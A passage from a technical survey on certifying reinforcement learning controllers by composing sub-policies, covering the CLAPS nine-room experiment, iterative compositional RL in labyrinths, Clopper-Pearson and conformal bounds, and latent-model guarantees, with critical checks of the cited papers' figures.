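The test in step 3 also lets CLAPS ignore a vertex without missing a route that would meet the requirement. Each further edge multiplies the product by at most 1, so a product below p stays below p.

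### The nine rooms, edge by edge

In the nine-room experiment, the environment limits the policy's command to between −1 and 1, scales it by 0.1 and adds noise from a triangular distribution. After failing to certify a single policy directly, Žikelić and colleagues trained a sub-policy for each edge between room centres, with a limit of four hours per edge. They initialised each sub-policy using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

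The table lists the certified edges from the highest bound to the lowest. Each pair gives a room's column and row, counted from 0. The robot starts in (0,0) and has to reach (2,2).

| From | To | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,0) | 75.1% |
| (2,1) | (2,2) | 74.5% |
| (1,1) | (1,2) | 73.3% |
| (0,0) | (0,1) | 72.3% |
| (0,1) | (1,1) | 72.2% |
| (1,0) | (2,0) | 71.4% |
| (1,2) | (2,1) | 68.5% |
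| (0,1) | (2,1) | 61.5% |
| (0,0) | (2,0) | 57.7% |

The best route goes up one room, right two rooms and up again, and has a bound of 0.33. A longer route goes from (0,1) to (1,1), then through (1,2) to (2,1), and ends with the same last edge. The product of its five edge bounds is 0.723 × 0.722 × 0.733 × 0.685 × 0.745, or about 0.195. The step from (1,2) to (2,1) is diagonal, which is odd for this building. If it is a misprint for a step from (1,2) straight to the target, the longer route has four edges and a bound of about 0.26, still below 0.33.

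Some edges cross two rooms at once, which can give a higher bound than two shorter edges. Going from (0,0) to (2,0) in one subtask has a bound of 0.577, while stopping at (1,0) gives 0.751 × 0.714, or about 0.536. Each handover multiplies the bound by another factor of roughly 0.7, so short edges are only an advantage if their bounds are much higher. But the longest edge, from the first room straight to the last, has no bound. The designer can't know the right length in advance, and a graph with edges of several lengths lets the algorithm choose.

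Žikelić and colleagues report the 33% without giving the required p. With p = 0.5, CLAPS would have failed. The best products at (2,1) and (1,2) are 0.445 and 0.383, so both vertices would fail the test in step 3, and CLAPS would never have trained the last edge of the winning route. With p = 0.95, it would have failed after trying the edges out of the first room, because none of them reaches 0.95.

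They conclude from the failure of the simplest route that a systematic decomposition has advantages over a manual one. The search over routes was systematic, but the room centres and the edges between them came from the designers' knowledge of the building. The formula requires only reaching the target room and avoiding walls, so the graph derived from it has a single edge. The experiment therefore supports searching a rich graph rather than committing to one route, but it does not show how to obtain the graph.

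### What 0.95 overall requires of each edge

If all k edges on a route have the same bound, that bound must be at least the k-th root of the required probability.

| Edges on the route | Bound needed on each edge for 0.95 overall | Failures allowed on each edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 1 in 20 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 1 in 59 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1 in 98 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 1 in 195 |

The failure probability allowed on each edge is roughly inversely proportional to the number of edges in the route. The last column gives the λ that a RASM with the simple bound 1 − 1/λ needs on each edge, such as 59 for a route of three edges. By the same formula, the highest bound in the nine rooms, 75.1%, corresponds to a λ of about 4. The logarithmic certificates of Badings and co-workers reached bounds far above the 0.983 required for each of three edges, so such requirements can be met on some tasks with two state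 variables, but their experiments did not include the nine rooms.

Dividing the required probability equally is often wrong because some subtasks are harder than others. Suppose a route with three edges must succeed with probability 0.95, and the best sub-policy for one edge succeeds with probability 0.96. The other two then need about 0.995 each. If the hard edge reaches only 0.94, no split works, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor, and the planner has to find another route. Generally, the planner can learn which edges are hard only during training, so it has to adjust the division as results come in.

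### Subsystems and the high-level model

Neary and colleagues developed a method for choosing the route and dividing the required probability, and extended it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023). The method composes subsystems, each with a sub-policy, an entry set, an exit set and a time limit. The designer supplies everything except the sub-policy. A subsystem succeeds if it reaches its exit set within the time limit. It has no separate unsafe set, because in their environments a robot that touches something dangerous stops there and never reaches the exit.

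A composability rule requires that, for any two subsystems, the exit set of one lies either entirely inside or entirely outside the entry set of the other. Without this rule, a subsystem might finish in a region where the next one can start from some states but not others, and the planner would have to track exactly where the robot stopped. With the rule, the planner only has to track which subsystem has just succeeded.

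The designer can replace the environment with a much smaller high-level model. Two environment states belong to the same high-level state if exactly the same subsystems can start from them and if both or neither are in the target. In a labyrinth, the high-level states are roughly the doorways. The model also has a failure state, from which no subsystem can start. An action in this model is the choice of a subsystem c. It leads to the high-level state that contains c's exit set with probability p_c, and to the failure state with probability 1 − p_c.

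This is a parametric MDP, meaning an MDP in which some transition probabilities are unknowns instead of numbers. An engineer can insert measured values of p_c and compute the plan with the highest probability of success, or leave the p_c unknown and find which values would let some plan reach the required probability.

Neary and colleagues prove that if every subsystem c succeeds within its time limit with probability at least p_c from every state in its entry set, then any planner reaches the target in the real environment with at least the probability that the model predicts.

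For a planner with a fixed route, this is the composition theorem again. The proof extends it to planners that choose at random or visit a room more than once. The proof lists every finite sequence of subsystems that ends at the goal in the model and shows by induction that a run in the environment follows each sequence with at least the probability the model assigns to it. Each run follows only one of these sequences, so their probabilities add up. For example, a planner that chooses with equal probability between two routes with bounds of 0.96 and 0.90 succeeds with probability at least 0.93.

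Since each subsystem has a single successor and any failure ends the task, at least one optimal planner in this model always follows a fixed path, the one with the highest product of p_c values. Choosing randomly between routes never does better. For known values of p_c, the method therefore chooses the same route as CLAPS would. It differs from CLAPS in how it sets the target values for training.

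The 2023 version also covers robots that can't observe their full state, such as those with only a camera. A sub-policy may use everything it has observed since its subtask began. The theorem still holds, because its premise is about the true state at the start of the subtask, whether or not the robot can observe it. However, the paper assumes that some mechanism stops the sub-policy when it reaches its exit set.

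### From one requirement to many

Suppose the whole task must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Neary and colleagues look for the values of p_c with the smallest sum for which some planner in the high-level model meets this requirement. Each subsystem c must then succeed with probability at least p_c.

To write this as an optimisation problem, they introduce a variable x(s, c) for the expected number of times that the planner starts subsystem c in high-level state s. On a route of three subsystems, the planner starts the first subsystem once, the second p₁ times on average, and the third p₁p₂ times. Arrivals at the goal then have probability p₁p₂p₃. In a general graph, the planner leaves each state as often as it arrives there, so for every state s other than the goal and the failure state,

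Σ_c x(s, c) = start(s) + Σ x(s′, c′) · p_c′.

Here start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 otherwise, and the sum on the right is over all pairs (s′, c′) where subsystem c′ leads from state s′ to s. Another constraint requires the same kind of sum for the goal to be at least 1 − δ. The solution also gives the plan, which is to choose c in state s with probability proportional to x(s, c).

The problem is bilinear because it multiplies two unknowns, x and p_c. Bilinear problems are harder to solve than linear ones, but the high-level model is small. The commercial solver Gurobi converts the problem into a mixed-integer linear program and finds a global optimum.

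The required probabilities of the subsystems on a route have the smallest sum for a given product when they are equal, so the first solution gives each subsystem on the route the same required probability. For an overall requirement of 0.95, these sum to about 3.95 on a route of four subsystems and about 4.95 on a route of five. Before training begins, the solver therefore selects the route with the fewest subsystems and sets no requirement for subsystems outside it.

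### Training, measuring and revising

The initial requirements may be impossible to meet, so Neary and colleagues put the optimisation inside a loop, called iterative compositional reinforcement learning.

1. Solve the optimisation problem for the current requirements p_c.
2. Choose the subsystem whose estimated success probability is furthest below its requirement, and train it for a fixed number of steps, with starting states drawn uniformly from its entry set.
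3. Run the trained sub-policy many times and use its success rate as the new estimate.
4. Add the estimate to the optimisation problem as a lower limit on p_c, since there is no reason to ask for less than the subsystem already achieves. If the subsystem has used up its training budget, make the estimate an upper limit as well.
5. Compute the best plan from the current estimates. Stop if its predicted success probability exceeds 1 − δ. Otherwise, return to step 1.

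The loop always ends, because the budgets are finite. If they run out before any plan is good enough, the optimisation problem has no solution and the program reports this. The designer can then allow more training, divide the task further or accept a higher failure probability. (The papers suggest lowering δ in this case, but δ is the permitted failure probability, so the designer has to raise it.)

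After the first round, the objective is the sum of the gaps between the requirements and the estimates. The estimates are constants at that point, so minimising the gaps is the same as minimising the requirements, and the plan changes because of the new limits. A subsystem that already works well adds nothing to the sum, so the solver may now choose a longer route made of trained subsystems over a shorter one with an untrained subsystem.

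This objective wrongly treats every percentage point as equally hard to gain. Raising one success probability from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.04 to the sum and raising another from 0 to 0.9 adds 0.9, although the last few points can take far more training. The solver may therefore keep selecting a nearly finished subsystem until the training budget runs out, even if that subsystem will never meet its requirement.

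### The labyrinth experiments

The test environment is a labyrinth with 12 subsystems, most of which cross one room. The robot starts in the top left corner and must reach the bottom left with probability at least 0.95. The direct route goes through rooms with lava, which ends the run on contact, but a detour avoids those rooms.

Neary and colleagues first used a grid version with 1,600 states, each a position and an orientation. The robot can turn left, turn right or move forward, and each action has a 10% chance of having the effect of a different one. They trained a subsystem with PPO for 50,000 steps at a time, up to a budget of 500,000, and estimated its success probability from 300 runs.

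The table shows the values of p_c in the optimisation problem at two points in the training.

| Subsystems | Part of the labyrinth | After 600,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Direct way, upper lava room | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 5 and 9 | Direct way | 1.00 each | 1.00 each |
| 1, 3, 8 and 10 | Detour | 0 | 0.99 each |
| 11 | Detour | 0.57 | 0.99 |
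| 2, 6 and 7 | Neither | 0 | 0 |

At first, the solver chose the direct route, which needs only four subsystems. The two values of 0.97 are consistent with splitting the required 0.95 equally between subsystems 0 and 4, with the other two already at 1, since the square root of 0.95 is about 0.975. After about 800,000 steps in total, subsystem 4 had used its budget and still succeeded in only 88% of runs, so no plan through the upper lava room could reach 0.95.

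The solver switched to the detour and set a required success probability of 0.99 for each of the detour's five subsystems, again an equal split. Once training had met these requirements, the predicted success probability rose above 0.95. The method never needed subsystems 2, 6 and 7 and did not train them. In total, it took fewer than two million steps, about 25 minutes on a laptop.

Ten repetitions with different random seeds all met the specification by 1.4 million steps, but they varied widely before that. Subsystem 4 learned to pass the lava with a probability of about 0.8 in some repetitions, but hardly ever succeeded within its budget in others.

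#### Learning from images

In the 2023 version of the experiment, the robot received a 140-by-140-pixel colour image of its immediate surroundings instead of its position, and the sub-policies used a convolutional network to process it. Subsystem 4 reached an estimated success probability of 0.94, and the high-level model predicted 0.91 for the whole direct route. This was four percentage points below the required probability, so the solver again switched to the detour.

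*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* presents this as evidence that a system can reason about its own chances of success even when its sub-policies work directly from images. The result also casts doubt on both papers' explanation that random slips caused the 0.88 in the first experiment. The slips were the same in both experiments, and a policy that knows its position and orientation could in principle do anything that an image-based policy does. If 0.94 was possible from images, the first sub-policy fell short because of its training rather than the environment. A requirement may therefore still be achievable when a learner exhausts its budget without meeting it.

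#### A rolling ball

A third version replaced the grid with a physics simulator, in which the robot pushes a ball through the labyrinth with forces of up to one newton. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity. Each entry or exit set contains all states in which the ball is within half a metre of a given point and moving at no more than half a metre per second. The speed limit matters because a ball that arrives too fast may roll into the lava before the next sub-policy can slow it down.

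A reward for arriving was not enough here, so Neary and colleagues added a per-step penalty that grew with the distance from the exit. This created an incentive to end the run quickly by rolling into the lava, so they also had to penalize touching it. As in the grid, the planner tried the direct route first and then switched to the detour.

#### Comparison with a single policy

For comparison, they trained a single policy for the whole labyrinth with the same algorithm and settings.

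| Version | With subsystems | Single policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, full observation | under 2 million steps | about 30 million steps |
| Rolling ball | 450,000 steps | no success after more than 13 million steps |

Both papers call this comparison unfair because the designer gave the subsystems their entry and exit sets, while the single policy had to find a route without this information. The step counts for the grid also exclude the runs used to estimate success probabilities. Even so, a factor of 15 or more is large, and it is consistent with the results for DiRL.

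### Reusing subsystems in a new labyrinth

The high-level model can also predict how well existing sub-policies will do in a new arrangement. The 2023 experiments tested this with the rolling ball in four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. Each sub-policy now received the ball's position relative to the point where its subtask began, so it could work wherever the room was.

In the first labyrinth, the learner trained three subsystems in a total of 150,000 steps. For the second, the solver kept the earlier estimates as limits on p_c, found a route with two old subsystems and one new one, and computed what the new one had to achieve. The learner then trained only that subsystem. In the fourth labyrinth, the planner built a complete route from old subsystems and predicted a success probability of at least 0.95 without any training or testing there.

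*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* describes the second system as guaranteed to meet its specification and the fourth as verified before deployment. In the second labyrinth, complete runs succeeded about as often as the model predicted. This supports the prediction, but a guarantee depends on the theorem, whose premise the experiments do not establish.

### Bounds in the theorem, estimates in the experiments

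The theorem requires each subsystem to succeed with probability at least p_c from every entry state. The experiments instead draw entry states at random, run the sub-policy 300 times in the grid and take the overall success rate. This estimates the average success probability over the entry states, which can be far above the worst case.

Neary and colleagues acknowledge that sampling gives only rough estimates of the lower bound, particularly for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many entry states. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to obtain a range for the lowest success probability. But if the runs start from different states, the inequality gives a range for the average success probability instead. The range would also be too wide for their requirements, since with 300 runs and 95% confidence its lower end is about 0.07 below the observed success rate.

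In the labyrinth where the subsystems were trained, the difference had little effect. The high-level model's predictions closely matched the measured success rate of the whole system. Neary and colleagues conclude from this that the estimates are good enough for high-level decisions, such as which subsystem to train next and when to abandon a route. The experiments support that conclusion. A wrong estimate here wastes training or leads to a worse route, but the designer can still measure the finished system's success rate.

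Reuse depends much more on the estimates. In a new labyrinth, a different sub-policy runs before each room and may leave the ball in a different part of the entry set, where the old average no longer applies. The prediction for the fourth labyrinth relied on estimated averages alone, so a test there could prove it wrong.

Neary and colleagues could have checked the premise exactly for the grid with full observation, because each sub-policy is a fixed rule on 1,600 states with known slip probabilities. The probability of reaching the exit from a state within t + 1 steps is the weighted average of the probabilities of reaching it from the possible next states within t steps. A short program can therefore compute this probability for every entry state and take the minimum. The rolling ball has four continuous state variables, so it would need certificates such as RASMs.

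Such certificates could be used in the training loop without changing the theorem, which holds however the bounds p_c were obtained. The loop would also give the verifier a definite target, such as 0.99 for each of five subsystems, whereas CLAPS searches for the highest provable value on every edge. However, verification would add computing time. CLAPS allowed four hours for each edge, and the highest probability it proved was 75.1%, while the entire training run for the rolling ball, including all the estimates, took about an hour on a laptop.

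## Guarantees when only a simulator is available

A certificate such as a RASM requires the system's equation, but engineers often have only a simulator, which they can run but not analyse. They can still obtain a statistical guarantee from sampled runs.

### From counted runs to a lower bound

Suppose a fixed controller succeeds in k of n independent runs. Let δ be the accepted probability of stating a false bound, so that the confidence is 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower bound

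k/n − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

This formula allows the same margin for every success rate, although rates near 0 or 1 vary less between samples. The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution instead. It is the success probability p at which a controller would have a chance of exactly δ of succeeding in k or more of the n runs. For 950 successes in 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.911 and Clopper-Pearson gives 0.937. (The figure of 0.907 given earlier for these runs comes from the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality.)

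If none of the n runs fails, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the p for which p^n = δ, because a controller with success probability p succeeds n times in a row with probability p^n. Certifying a success probability of 0.99 with 99% confidence therefore requires 0.99^n ≤ 0.01, which takes 459 runs. Hoeffding's inequality would require 23,026. An engineer who wants to allow for one failure has to plan 662 runs from the start.

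Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of runs from 459 to only 688. Certifying a higher success probability takes many more runs, with 4,603 needed for 0.999 and about 4.6 million for 0.999999. The logarithmic certificates described earlier took about as long for 0.999999 as for 0.8.

The bound applies to the success probability averaged over the tests' distribution of starting states. The composition theorem needs a bound that holds from every entry state, which random starts can't provide without further assumptions. For example, if a controller always fails from a region where one in a thousand runs starts, the probability that none of 459 runs starts there is 0.63.

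Each run also needs a time limit, which keeps the bound valid for reach-avoid tasks. For a task such as "never touch a wall", the bound applies only up to that limit.

The controller must not depend on the test results either. An engineer who tests 20 versions and keeps the best has 20 chances of a lucky result. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this but increases the number of runs per version to 757. The engineer needs fewer runs if they choose a version using one set of runs and then test it on 459 new ones.

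### Testing ten components or the whole chain

If a chain has ten components, each with a bound that holds at 99% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is false can be as high as 10%. For 99% confidence in all ten, each bound gets a tenth of the permitted error, δ = 0.001. Certifying a success probability of at least 0.99 for one component then takes 688 runs without a failure, and certifying all ten takes 6,880. The product of the bounds is 0.99^10, or about 0.904.

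Showing that the assembled controller succeeds with probability at least 0.904 takes only 46 runs without a failure. Each run contains ten subtasks, so this amounts to 460 subtask runs, compared with 6,880 for testing the components separately. Component testing takes 15 times as many because it shows that every component reaches 0.99, which is more than the chain needs. A chain with one component at 0.95 and nine near 1 would also reach 0.904.

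Pooling the component tests removes the need for extra runs. The probability that all ten components pass 46 runs each is the product of their success probabilities, raised to the power 46. If that product were below 0.904, this probability would be at most 1%. So if all 460 component runs succeed, we can conclude with 99% confidence that the product is at least 0.904. Testing the whole chain takes the same number of subtask runs. However, the pooled test does not certify that any individual component has a success probability of at least 0.99.

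For a single task, testing each component separately does not reduce the amount of simulation needed. Testing the whole chain also starts each sub-policy where the previous one actually stopped, and it includes any switching errors, shared battery or steady draught that the simulator models. Component tests include these only if someone builds them into the starting states.

Component tests are useful because engineers can reuse them. Suppose ten tasks each use all ten components in a different order, and the ten guarantees must hold together with 99% confidence. Each task then needs 69 complete runs, for a total of 6,900 subtask runs. The 6,880 component runs are about as many, and they also cover an eleventh task. However, reusing them works only if the components' success rates still apply when the order changes.

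#### Combining tests with proofs

Gathering evidence for a single task takes less computation when part of the evidence comes from a proof. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that gives each component a contract, consisting of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The user can support a contract with simulated runs, a proof in the proof assistant Lean 4, or an outside assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool combines the resulting probabilities and records which evidence supports which conclusion.

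One of their examples is a car's automatic emergency brake with three distance sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. When both guarantees apply, two readings lie within the permitted error, so the median does too, whatever the camera reports. A proof therefore covers the perception system in these conditions, and testing can concentrate on other conditions.

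Suppose the proven conditions make up 80% of all driving. An overall success probability of 0.99 then requires only 0.95 in the remaining 20%, and certifying that takes 90 runs instead of 459. The 80% figure has to come from the model of the environment, and if it is wrong, the conclusion is wrong too. In both case studies, the brake and a drone, Vin and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees than testing the whole system gives with the same computing budget. They consider only finite runs and leave guarantees without a time limit to future work.

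They also point out that after a change, only the changed components need new tests. In the pooled test of ten components, an engineer who retrains one could replace its 46 runs and keep the other 414. But retraining a component can shift the starting states of its successor.

### Correcting for different starting states

A simple correction can account for a change in the distribution of starting states between the tests and a new task. Suppose a sub-policy fails with probability q on average over the starting states in the tests, and no starting state is more than r times as likely in the new task as in the tests. Each state then contributes at most r times as much to the average failure probability, so the sub-policy fails in the new task with probability at most r·q.

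For example, suppose the tests draw starts uniformly from a square, but in the new task the robot always starts in one quarter of it, also uniformly. Then r = 4, and a success bound of 0.99 falls to 0.96. For ten such components, the product falls from 0.904 to about 0.66. The controller described earlier, which always fails from one corner of its starting square, has q = 0.05. If its predecessor always stops in that corner, again uniformly, then r = 20 and the bound on failure is 1, which is the true failure probability.

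If the new task uses starting states that the tests could never have drawn, no finite r exists and the old tests give no guarantee. Engineers can prevent this by testing from a broad distribution. Establishing r is still difficult when the state has many variables, because it requires knowing how densely the predecessor's final states cluster.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses samples to compute a bound that the next sample will probably satisfy. Each run of a controller can be scored by, for example, its smallest distance from an obstacle or the margin by which it satisfies an STL formula. If the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the 100th run's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is at least the lowest of the first 99 scores with probability at least 0.99. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains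 that this construction uses only data, without knowledge of the environment.

This method needs far fewer runs than the 459 above, but its guarantee is weaker. The 0.99 is an average over both the possible sets of 99 runs and the next run. Once an engineer has computed a limit from one set, later runs may fall below that limit more than 1% of the time. If the scores are continuous, the probability of computing such a limit is 0.99^99, or about 0.37. Reducing that probability to 1% again takes 459 runs.

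The guarantee also holds only on average over starting states. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites earlier proofs that no finite sample can give a guarantee conditional on each individual input. Without further assumptions, this rules out the bound that the composition theorem needs, which must hold for every entry state. An engineer can still get a separate guarantee for each of a few groups of starting states, for example by collecting separate runs for each door through which a robot can enter a room.

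Some recent work with temporal logic applies conformal prediction to the formula instead of the controller. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) learns STL formulas from data, and *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates written instructions into LTL. A guarantee on the translation can complement one on the controller. If the translation is correct with probability 0.95 and the controller satisfies the translated formula with probability 0.95, then by the union bound the robot does what the user meant with probability at least 0.90.

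#### Risk limits for a chain of policies

In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) study a problem closer to composed controllers. Each edge of an acyclic graph has a trained policy, and each run of a policy has a loss. For a drone, the loss is the negative of its smallest distance from an obstacle. The loss of a path is the largest loss on any of its edges. They look for the path with the smallest value-at-risk, which is the threshold that the loss stays below with probability 1 − α.

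Their algorithm divides the permitted risk α among the edges. With α = 0.1 and two edges, it might allow a risk of 0.05 on each. If each edge's loss stays below its own limit with probability 0.95, both do so with probability at least 0.9, by the union bound. The algorithm finds a good division as follows:

1. It divides α into a fixed number of equal portions and goes through the vertices in order.
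2. For each vertex and each number of portions already used, it stores the best path so far, the loss limit for that path, and a sample of the states in which the drone arrives.
3. To extend a path, it runs the next policy from the stored states. If the edge receives a risk of β, the limit for the edge is the loss that a fraction 1 − β of these runs do not exceed.
4. The limit for the longer path is the larger of the old limit and the limit for the new edge.

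As in DiRL, the algorithm passes arrival states along the path, so each policy starts from the states its predecessors produce. The running time grows polynomially with the graph's size, even though the graph may have exponentially many paths. Shabadi and Alur prove that the result is asymptotically near-optimal when the losses on different edges are independent. In tests with reinforcement learning policies on navigation safety and fair use of resources, the algorithm found the best paths and tolerated moderate correlation between losses.

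The published algorithm uses the observed fractions without a margin for sampling error, so its output is an estimate rather than a bound with a stated confidence. It also keeps the lowest of many estimates, which favours paths whose estimates are low by chance. New runs along the chosen path would correct both problems. The loss measures only how the drone flies, so the engineer still has to bound the probability that it arrives.

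### Learning a small model of each room

Counting successes gives a planner one number for each sub-policy. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) instead learn a small model of each room together with its policies, and use these models to plan the route. Unlike CLAPS, their method needs only a simulator.

The designer supplies a map, which is a graph with a room at each vertex. Each room is an MDP with unknown transition probabilities and has a separate policy for each direction the agent can leave in. An entrance function gives the distribution of starting states for each direction the agent can arrive from. The task is to reach a target room without entering a bad state on the way.

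#### The latent model and its loss

A latent model is a finite MDP that approximates a much larger system. A function φ maps each state s of the real room to a latent state φ(s). The policy takes only φ(s) as input, so the same policy can run in both the room and the model. Training alternates between improving the policy with deep Q-learning (a standard reinforcement learning method) and improving φ and the model's transition probabilities.

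The transition loss L measures how well the model predicts single steps. For each state and action, the real room and the model each give a distribution over the next latent state. The total variation distance between these distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of latent states. L is the average of this distance over the states that the policy visits in the long run, so it lies between 0 and 1.

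The quantity to predict is the discounted value V, which is the expected reward if success after k steps earns γ^k and failure earns 0. The latent model has its own value V̄, which a program can compute exactly because the model is finite. The difference between V and V̄ at the start of an episode is at most

L / (ξ(1 − γ)),

where ξ is the fraction of time steps at which the simulator resets, and 1/ξ is therefore the average length of an episode.

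The bound has a short derivation. Let G be the average gap between the two values over the states that the policy visits.

1. The gap at a state has two causes: the gap at the next state, and the model's error in predicting that state. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the prediction error adds at most L on average.
2. In the long run, the next states have the same distribution as the present ones. Their average gap is also G, and so G ≤ γ(G + L). Solving this gives G ≤ γL/(1 − γ).
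3. The reset state makes up a fraction ξ of the average, so the gap there is at most G/ξ. The value at the reset state is γ times the value at the start of an episode, because the start comes one step later. Dividing by γ gives the bound.

#### Planning with discounted values

The planner solves a small MDP whose states are the doors through which the agent has entered a room and whose actions are the doors through which it can leave. If the agent crosses one room in i steps and the next in j steps, the product of its discounted results, γ^i and γ^j, is γ^(i+j), the same as for a single run of i+j steps. The planner can therefore treat each room's value as a success probability and multiply these values along the route. The planning MDP grows with the map, not with the number of states inside the rooms.

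Unlike in CLAPS, the planner has to remember how the agent entered the current room. In one example, the policy for leaving to the right leads to a bad state if the agent entered through one door, but is correct if it entered through another. Delgrange and colleagues prove that remembering the previous room is enough for an optimal planner.

The multiplication gives the exact value if the distribution of starting states depends only on the door. In the experiments, moving adversaries can cross between rooms, so what the agent meets may also depend on how long it took to arrive. The agent's remaining life points also carry over between rooms. The planning model includes these effects only as averages.

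#### Carrying the guarantee over to the whole building

Each room's loss is an average over the states visited in training, where the agent starts from a distribution that the designer chose. The finished controller enters the room from other rooms, so it may visit different states, and the model may be poor there. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the guarantee still carries over under a coverage assumption: every state that the controller keeps visiting in a room must also be one that training in that room keeps visiting. The gap for the whole building is then at most

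(L_I + K · L_avg) / (ξ(1 − γ)).

L_I is the error in a learned model of the entrance function, L_avg is the average of the rooms' transition losses, and K is a constant that corrects for the change in starting states. The theorem states that K exists but does not give its size.

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives a formula for K that applies when the same starting states are possible in training and in use. Let m be the largest ratio, in either direction, between a starting state's probability in training and its probability in use. The main factor in K is m raised to the power of the number of states. With m = 1.1 and only 100 states, this factor is about 13,800.

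A much smaller factor, m², is enough. Changing the start distribution multiplies the expected number of visits to any state per episode by at most m and shortens the average episode by a factor of at most m. The fraction of time spent in a state therefore grows by a factor of at most m², however many states there are. For m = 1.1, this bound is 1.21.

This correction assumes a fixed policy. The theory in *Deep SPI* (2025) allows the policy to change, as long as the ratio of new to old action probabilities stays below 1/γ. For γ = 0.99, no action's probability may increase by more than about 1% of its old value.

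### Predictions and measurements in two environments

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in ViZDoom, a research environment based on the video game Doom. In the grid world, adversaries patrol rooms of 20 by 20 cells, and the agent loses a life point when it touches one. In ViZDoom, the agent observes a game frame and its own speed, angle and health, while adversaries chase it through eight rooms. Because the latent representation works across rooms, each environment needed only four policies, one for each direction. A single deep Q-network trained on the whole nine-room grid had difficulty learning the task, even with extra rewards for progress.

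In the table, the latent model's prediction should match the measured discounted value in the last column. The success rate is higher than both because it is not discounted.

| Environment | Adversaries | Success rate | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life point | 11 | 0.547 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 life points | 11 | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
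| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 life points | 23 | 0.493 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 life points | 23 | 0.567 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 life points | 47 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| ViZDoom, 8 rooms | 8 | 0.893 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| ViZDoom, 8 rooms | 14 | 0.780 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| ViZDoom, 8 rooms | 20 | 0.393 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In ViZDoom the predictions are accurate. With 8 adversaries, the model predicts 0.242 and the measured value is 0.234. Both values fall as the number of adversaries rises, although the policies and latent models stay the same.

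The predictions are poor in the grid world. With nine rooms and three life points, the model predicts 0.434, over 40 times the measured 0.010. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid predictions consistent with the observations, apparently because each lies between the measured value and the success rate. But that range runs from 0.010 to 0.700 here, so a prediction within it can still be far off, and the theorem applies only to the discounted value.

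The larger grids test reuse, since the policies and latent models came from the nine-room version. The policies still succeeded in about half of the runs with 25 rooms, but in fewer than 3% with 49 rooms and 47 adversaries. Reuse also required some new simulation because, according to the 2024 version, the researchers learned the entrance function by running the policies at random in the assembled environment.

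#### What the gap bound gives for these losses

The reported losses for the four directions run from 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in ViZDoom. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies them by 100. Even if every episode lasted a single step, so that ξ = 1, the bound on the gap would be at least 32. With episodes of 100 steps, it would be at least 3,200. The two values being compared lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1, and the bound gives no information about any of these controllers.

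Delgrange and colleagues use their losses to compare the two environments, but do not insert them into the bound. They point out that ViZDoom has both lower losses and better predictions. This observation is reasonable, but it is based on only two environments and does not guarantee any value. The 2024 version lists refining the bounds as future work, but does not mention that they are too large to be informative in the experiments.

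To bring the bound down to 0.1 with 100-step episodes, L would have to be at most 0.00001. The method of estimating L makes this even harder. It averages the probabilities that the model assigned to the next latent states that occurred, then subtracts the average from 1. Suppose the next latent state is one of two, each with probability 0.5, and the model is exactly right. The true loss is then 0, but the estimate is 0.5. The estimate therefore stays high in a noisy environment even for a perfect model, and the reported losses may greatly overstate the true ones.

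Estimating this quantity from samples also introduces error. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent transitions are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, but an estimate to within 0.00001 needs about 15 billion.

Testing the assembled controller directly gives much more information about these tasks. The success rate of 0.893 in ViZDoom corresponds to 134 successes in 150 runs, and the other reported rates also match whole numbers of successes in 150 runs. If these were independent runs of one fixed controller, its success probability is at least 0.84 at 95% confidence, by the Clopper-Pearson bound. That bound applies only to this map with eight initial adversaries. With 20 adversaries, the same policies succeeded in 39% of runs, so a change in the environment requires a new test.

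## Several exits, retries and tasks that never end

A product of bounds counts every run that misses the planned exit as a failure. Some of those runs can still succeed. The robot may roll back to the bottom of a ramp and try again, or leave a room by the wrong door and find another route. Counting these successes can raise the bound considerably. Tasks that never end are a separate problem, because a product of equal bounds below 1 tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

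### Retrying after a failure

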